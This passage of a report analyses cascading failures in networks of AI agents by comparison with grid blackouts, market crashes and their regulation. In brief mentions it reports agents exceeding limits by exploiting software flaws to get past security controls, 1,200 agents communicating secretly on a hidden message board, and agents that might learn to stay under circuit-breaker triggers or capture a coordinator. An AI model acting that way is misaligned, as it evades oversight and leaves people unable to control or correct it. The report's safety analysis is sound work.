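When Suresh Babu and Agrawal allowed only one recovery attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for planning again. With five attempts, all three methods exceeded 99%. Two plain retries succeeded in 93.8% of runs, about the same as one self-healing attempt, so a business with simple, short-lived faults may not need self-healing. Self-healing was weakest when a tool was completely unavailable, succeeding in 75.3% of those runs.

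In another experiment, tools returned wrong but plausible answers. When self-healing ran without its checker, 17.6% of these runs ended in an unnoticed error, slightly more than with any other method. None did with the checker. Removing the checker made no difference for faults that produced an error message.

These numbers are weak evidence about real agents, because the simulated runs didn't use a language model. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also designed both the faults and the matching remedies. In a small test with a live model, every method succeeded in all 30 runs. Self-healing recovered from detected failures more often than plain retrying (46.7% compared with 20.0%), but no more often than planning again. Adding the checker raised success from 29 runs in 30 to all 30, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study gives good reasons to match the remedy to the fault and to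 limit the attempts, but it doesn't establish how much a business would gain.

### How much time people have

Whether a person can stop a cascade depends on how fast it spreads and whether anyone notices. The Dominican blackout of November 2025 went from an operator's mistake to total collapse in 2 minutes and 4 seconds, according to UASD. The table compares it with other cases.

| Event | Time from the first failure to the collapse or main loss | Could people have stopped it? |
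|---|---|---|
| Chile's southern island, 2025 | About 5 seconds after the split | No |
| Iberia, 2025 | 27 seconds after the Granada trip | No |
| Dominican Republic, 2025 | 2 minutes | Very unlikely |
| E-Mini crash, 2010 | 13 minutes | Perhaps, but an automatic pause did |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Yes, with a way to switch off the router |
| Ohio, 2003 | 61 minutes until the cascade was out of control | Yes, if they had noticed early |
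| AI Village contact list, 2025 | 4 days | Yes, and people tried |

Some cascades leave a little time at first. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes one that began when a broken wire disconnected a line. Overloads began to grow a couple of minutes later, after generation had unexpectedly dropped. But many human remedies, such as starting another power station, take far longer.

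A business can estimate which responses it has to automate by comparing how fast an error spreads with how fast people can respond. Suppose an on-call engineer needs five minutes to answer an alert, 15 to understand it and five to act. If the number of faulty reports doubles every five minutes, it will have grown 32-fold by the time the engineer has finished. The first response therefore has to be automatic, and it should be simple and easy to reverse, such as holding outgoing messages or blocking a tool. People can then diagnose the cause without the damage growing. If an error takes days to spread, people have enough time to respond, and the money is better spent on detecting the error than on automating the response.

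### AI agents as emergency staff

AI agents might seem ideal for responding quickly, because they can both diagnose and act. In a blog post, *On-Call is Now Theatre*, the software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should take every alert first, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. He has founded a company on this idea.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do so and expects the agents to succeed in many cases. He worries about difficult incidents that the agents make worse while trying to help. People who join later would face the original problem, the effects of several failed repairs, and agents that may still be changing things. He compares this with aircraft accidents in which complex automation behaved in ways the crew didn't expect. He thinks more capable models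 won't necessarily solve the problem, because their behaviour may become harder to predict. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's account of incidents in which its agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls.

Tane's argument predates this warning but partly answers it, because his agents are supposed to call a person when they can't work something out. Hochstein doubts that they will do so in time. A better reply is that people have the same weakness, since Knight Capital's staff spread the failure from one server to eight without AI. An agent's repairs can also have limits that don't depend on its judgement. After two failed attempts, for instance, the system could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and alert a person. This would prevent the struggle between people and agents that Hochstein imagines, but the first attempt could still do serious damage.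 For now it seems sensible to let agents investigate freely but restrict their repairs to actions that people can undo.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators begin with black-start plants, often hydroelectric ones, which can start using their own batteries or diesel generators. A black-start plant sends power along a line to a larger station so that it can start too. The connected stations form an island, a section of the grid that runs separately from the rest. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because each block has to match what the island's generators can supply. When two islands are stable, operators match their frequency and voltage and join them.

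A grid can also restart using power from working neighbours, and Spain began that way. *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04. This power supported the first islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, and ran the equipment that gas plants needed to start.

In Spain, black-start attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to energise those areas from neighbouring zones, as Power Magazine reports. By 15:30 eight islands were running, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal had to start alone because its only neighbour was also blacked out. Its two black-start plants started at 16:11 and 17:26, and a line from Spain came back into service at 18:36. The Portuguese grid was fully restored at 00:22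 and the Spanish one at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00.

Communication was one of the main problems. The grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and power stations failed, so operators had trouble reaching the people whose equipment they needed. Solar plants that nobody could control remotely also upset the balance of the small islands. The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years. It also called for rules on when solar plants may reconnect, and for at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks.

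The same circular dependence can affect a software company. Facebook's outage of October 2021 lasted about six hours, partly because it disabled the internal tools engineers needed to fix it. Similarly, a repair agent can't help a network if it runs on the model provider that has failed. A business needs at least one way to restart that uses a different provider, separate passwords and written instructions that people can follow without AI. It also has to practise restarting this way, since an untested black-start plan may fail, as several did in Spain.

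### Restarting agents without restarting the error

Agents' files and shared notes survive a restart, whereas a power grid retains nothing from a cascade once operators have repaired the equipment and restored the voltage. If a false sales figure caused the cascade and is still in the shared notes, the restarted agents will read it and the cascade will begin again. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents that had adopted a claim almost never dropped it on their own, so waiting for the network to correct itself is unlikely to work.

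The usual remedy is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the network's state saved before the failure, but it can be hard to choose one without errors. Suppose a false figure entered the memory on Monday and someone noticed it on Friday. If the business keeps daily copies for only three days, every copy contains the figure. The business should therefore keep copies for longer than the longest time it takes to discover an error, which was at least four days in the AI Village.

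Restoring Monday's copy also discards four days of good work. If the memory records where each entry came from, as in the tracing layer that Xie and colleagues built, engineers can remove the false figure and whatever the agents derived from it, and keep the rest. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't unsend an e-mail or cancel a payment, so the agents need an accurate list of what they did after the checkpoint, or they may repeat those actions.

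For the network that writes market reports, a careful restart might go like this:

1. Block all outgoing actions and changes to the shared memory, and save a copy for the investigation.
2. Find when the error entered, and restore or clean the memory.
3. Start one research agent, the writer and the checker on reports with known answers.
4. Give them a few real reports, and have a person read each one before it goes out.
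5. Add the remaining agents and a larger share of the work in steps, pausing if errors rise.

Before the last step, engineers should also check that the two groups are using the same model version, instructions and facts, just as grid operators match frequency and voltage before joining islands. Two groups that have worked apart may each treat a customer's report as still unsent.

The backlog limits how quickly the network can return to normal. If it normally receives 80 tasks an hour and can handle 100, a five-hour stoppage leaves 400 tasks waiting. After a full restart, it can clear only 20 of these an hour, so it needs another 20 hours to catch up. Releasing all 400 at once could overload the agents and start a new cascade, as the backlog did at Amazon. The business can shorten the wait by dropping tasks that no longer matter, much as a grid sheds load, but it should decide in advance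 which tasks it can drop.

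## Who would run the checks

A business can test its own agents but can't make a supplier test theirs. Grid companies faced the same problem with their neighbours and mostly solved it after large blackouts.

An N-1 study needs institutions as well as engineers. Someone has to maintain a model of the whole grid, and the owners of lines and power stations have to supply accurate data for it. In North America, a NERC standard requires them to do so at least every 13 months. Failing the study has to carry a penalty, and someone has to publish the causes of each large failure so that other companies can correct their own models.

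For almost 40 years, American utilities could not be fined for breaking NERC's reliability rules. Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after the 1965 blackout, and following its rules was voluntary. NERC had been asking Congress for binding rules since the late 1990s, but Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy had broken several rules that day, and nobody could fine it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 did that. FERC approved 83 standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

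### Europe, 4 November 2006

European operators instead bound each other by a contract, in force from July 2005, to follow the technical rules in the handbook of their association, UCTE. UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes a grid disturbance 16 months after the contract took effect.

A shipyard had asked the German operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double line across the river Ems at 1 a.m. on 5 November, so that a new cruise ship could pass. E.ON Netz ran an N-1 check on its own grid and informed its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which checked theirs. All three grids passed. E.ON Netz and TenneT also agreed to reduce the capacity available for trade between their grids during those hours.

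On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the switching forward by three hours. E.ON Netz rechecked its own grid and provisionally agreed, but told its neighbours only at 7 p.m. on the 4th. It was also too late to reduce trade for the new hours, because the capacity was already fixed under the market's rules. Shortly before the switching, RWE calculated that its grid would remain secure. E.ON Netz's staff wrongly assumed the same of theirs without calculating it.

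With the double line off, more power flowed through a line that connected E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's. The relay at E.ON Netz's end would trip at 3,000 amperes, but the one at RWE's end at 2,100. E.ON Netz's dispatchers told investigators they didn't know this. RWE said it had supplied the figures, most recently in 2003, and had also mentioned its settings by phone that evening.

At 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz joined two busbars in a substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line tripped two seconds later. Within about 15 more seconds, the continental grid split into three pieces, and more than 15 million households lost power.

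Each company had mainly checked whether its own grid would be secure, and nobody had properly checked the combined grid for the new time. UCTE recommended that operators simulate failures outside their own borders, run N-1 checks continuously and test remedies by calculation. It also called for a platform where every operator could see the state of the whole grid.

Gerard Maas of TenneT, one of the companies involved, chaired the inquiry, and the committee relied on the operators' data without auditing it. It also declined to judge liability, which may have encouraged the companies to be open. The regulators' association, ERGEG, published a separate account, *Blackout of 4 November 2006* (2007). Agence Europe quoted the British regulator John Mogg as saying the blackout showed the need for "proper regulatory oversight" of an integrated grid. In 2017, an EU regulation turned the main operating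 rules into law, including the duty to consider failures on neighbouring grids.

### Rules for trading firms and exchanges

US regulators have put duties on the places that stock orders must pass through. Stock markets have no central body, like a grid operator, that decides how much each firm may trade.

The first is the broker. Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in 2012, so the legal duty to have controls did not ensure that they worked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in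 the first case under the rule.

The second is the exchange. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their capacity, keep backup systems far enough away to survive a regional disaster, and report significant failures. Important members must take part in a test of the backup plans at least once a year. The rule doesn't cover most brokers, and in 2025 the SEC dropped a proposal to extend it to the largest ones.

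Neither rule gives anyone a view of the whole market. After the 2010 crash, regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of it, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of every order. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. The record has cost well over $100 million a year, and after objections about privacy the SEC stopped requiring the names of individual investors in 2025. A central log of agents' actions would probably lead to similar delays and disputes.

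### Three settings for agents

How much of this a network of agents can copy depends mainly on who owns the agents.

| Duty | One company runs all the agents | Companies linked by contracts | Open ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the dependencies | Feasible, except for suppliers' own suppliers | Each company maps its part and discloses agreed details | Feasible only for the largest shared services |
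| Test single failures | Feasible in an isolated copy | Joint tests of a few agreed failures | Providers can test their own services, but nobody can test the whole |
| Stop agents in an emergency | Feasible | Each company can disconnect a partner | Platforms and model providers can block their own customers |
| Investigate failures | Feasible with good logs | Feasible if the contract gives access to logs | Needs a law or voluntary cooperation |

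A single company can take on nearly every duty of a grid operator. Reid and colleagues assumed this setting in 2025, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. But the company may lack independence, since the team that wants to launch the agents may also decide whether they passed their tests. The company could give someone outside the team the power to block a launch, and ask a senior executive to certify the tests, as brokers must.

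Contracts between companies can assign some of these duties. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, agent A hires agent B, which hires agent C. A has no contract with C, so B has to check C's work and send A signed evidence of the check. If C's mistake harms A, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

The longer the chain, the less the person at the start can know about its end, so the proposal includes "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. This settles who pays, but it doesn't reveal that B and C both depend on the same model provider, so the contracts would also need a clause on disclosing shared services. Even then, the disclosed information might go unused. Before the 2006 disturbance, E.ON Netz and RWE had a binding agreement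 and had exchanged their relay settings, but the dispatchers didn't use the settings.

In an open ecosystem, agents deal with strangers and nobody is responsible for the result. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid this by keeping agents inside controlled markets with an entry requirement. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity, listed in a central directory and tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading between agents when activity became abnormal. These controls would in effect give the market an operator. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures don't yet exist in finished form, and that the less agents can affect the outside world, the less useful an enclosed market is.

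*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by contrast, argues that central registries are unlikely to scale. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because these registries would track agents' skills, past work and current availability, which change constantly, whereas an agent's owner seldom changes. But neither proposal would provide the list of each agent's dependencies that an N-1 study needs.

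### What exists in late 2026

Governments have mostly published advice about agent networks. Reid and colleagues' 2026 study for the Australian government describes the risks when agents from different organisations interact, the possible controls, and who could apply them. Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. The US standards agency, NIST, started an initiative on agent standards in February and has proposed work on how agents should prove their identity and permissions.

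Agent identification is already in limited commercial use. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an online shop check a digital signature to confirm that a shopping agent is approved. This helps the shop block impostors and trace bad orders. The signature doesn't show which model the agent runs on, or how many of the shop's other customers would disappear if that model failed.

Financial supervisors have come closest to mapping shared dependencies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. In November 2025 supervisors used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical, which puts them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Financial Stability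 Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the main economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on it.

Existing duties to report incidents target other kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. If a faulty update made the agents of a thousand companies send wrong invoices for a day, the provider might not have to report it under either law.

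Investigations therefore depend largely on companies' goodwill. Amazon published an account of its 2025 outage, but it chose what to include. METR investigated the OpenAI agents that had been communicating in secret, but as a private non-profit it can't compel a company to hand over evidence.

The research is also at an early stage. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million in grants, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, and with support from Google.org. The grants cover realistic test environments, how agent networks fail, the security of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor large groups of agents. Google DeepMind said the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of such groups did not yet exist. If a regulator required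 an N-1 study of an open ecosystem today, nobody would know how to do it.

### Who should be in charge

A central coordinator could run the checks, and there is some evidence that this helps within a single team of agents. According to VentureBeat, research by Google and MIT found that errors grew 17-fold when agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work, which the lead author attributed to catching errors before they reached the final result. But a coordinator for a whole economy of agents would know a great deal about every company's business, and its own failure would be the worst one to plan for. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it and turn off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

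Europe's grid, which has never had a single operator, suggests a compromise. UCTE credited the automatic load shedding in each operator's area with preventing a Europe-wide blackout in 2006, but the operators lacked a shared view of the grid. A body that collected information about shared dependencies but could not control anyone's agents would provide much of the benefit with less danger of abuse.

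Even so, companies would resist handing over the information. Agents' logs contain customer data and trade secrets, and a complete map of dependencies would help an attacker choose a target. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that a trusted service could confirm that work is on track without revealing the raw logs. That suits checks on a single task better than a study of how failures spread, because someone doing such a study has to see the dependencies. Grid planners share sensitive data under confidentiality rules, and a small group of supervisors could do the same.

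Secrecy can also be a deliberate safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers of the circuit breakers, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. But a company can't plan for a breaker whose setting it doesn't know, as E.ON Netz's dispatchers found. The market's overseers could perhaps tell each company's engineers the settings and keep them from the agents, though keeping them secret would be hard if agents help write the plans.

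Common technical standards need less central power. Protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other are already widely used, but they specify how to exchange messages, not how well a network must survive a failure. A resilience standard could require every agent to have an owner, a safe default state, a limit on retries and a way for others to stop it. The obstacle is cost. The full set of single-failure tests for the ten-component example took 9,000 runs. At $1 a run, that is $9,000, a minor expense for a bank but a significant one for a start-up that changes its prompts every week and has to rerun the tests. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safer agents may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for certified agents. They also propose lighter disclosure duties for small developers.

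Liability lets each company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for the damage if they fail. This works badly when the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a small firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 million of damage, and the firm has only $50,000. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, but the firm can expect to pay only $500. It has no financial reason to spend $5,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to cover the full loss and would charge careless firms more. But an insurer relies on its customers not all making claims at once, and a bad update to a model they share could cause them to.

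The simplest proposal is to limit the number of agents that may work together. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large swarms should be illegal because people can supervise only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". His concern about supervision is reasonable, since ten agents can form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 in the incident that METR investigated could form 719,400. Some businesses might lose little by keeping groups small. Research from NTT and Harvard, described in destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), found that beyond a certain number, which depends on the task, extra agents can split a group into camps that disagree about the same evidence.

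But the limit would be hard to apply to the cases that worry Davenport. The 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately, so they would have counted as 1,200 groups of one until an inspector discovered their hidden message board. The limit would also allow a thousand companies to run nine agents each on the same model, although one bad update could disrupt all 9,000. And it would forbid some valuable work, including the effort by about 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

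A number could still be useful as a threshold for extra duties, much as the North American grid standard is stricter for lines above 300 kV. A company that ran more than, say, 50 connected agents might have to keep a map and test single failures. For a model provider, the number of customers who depend on it would be a better measure, since the provider may run no agents itself but could still stop all its customers' agents.
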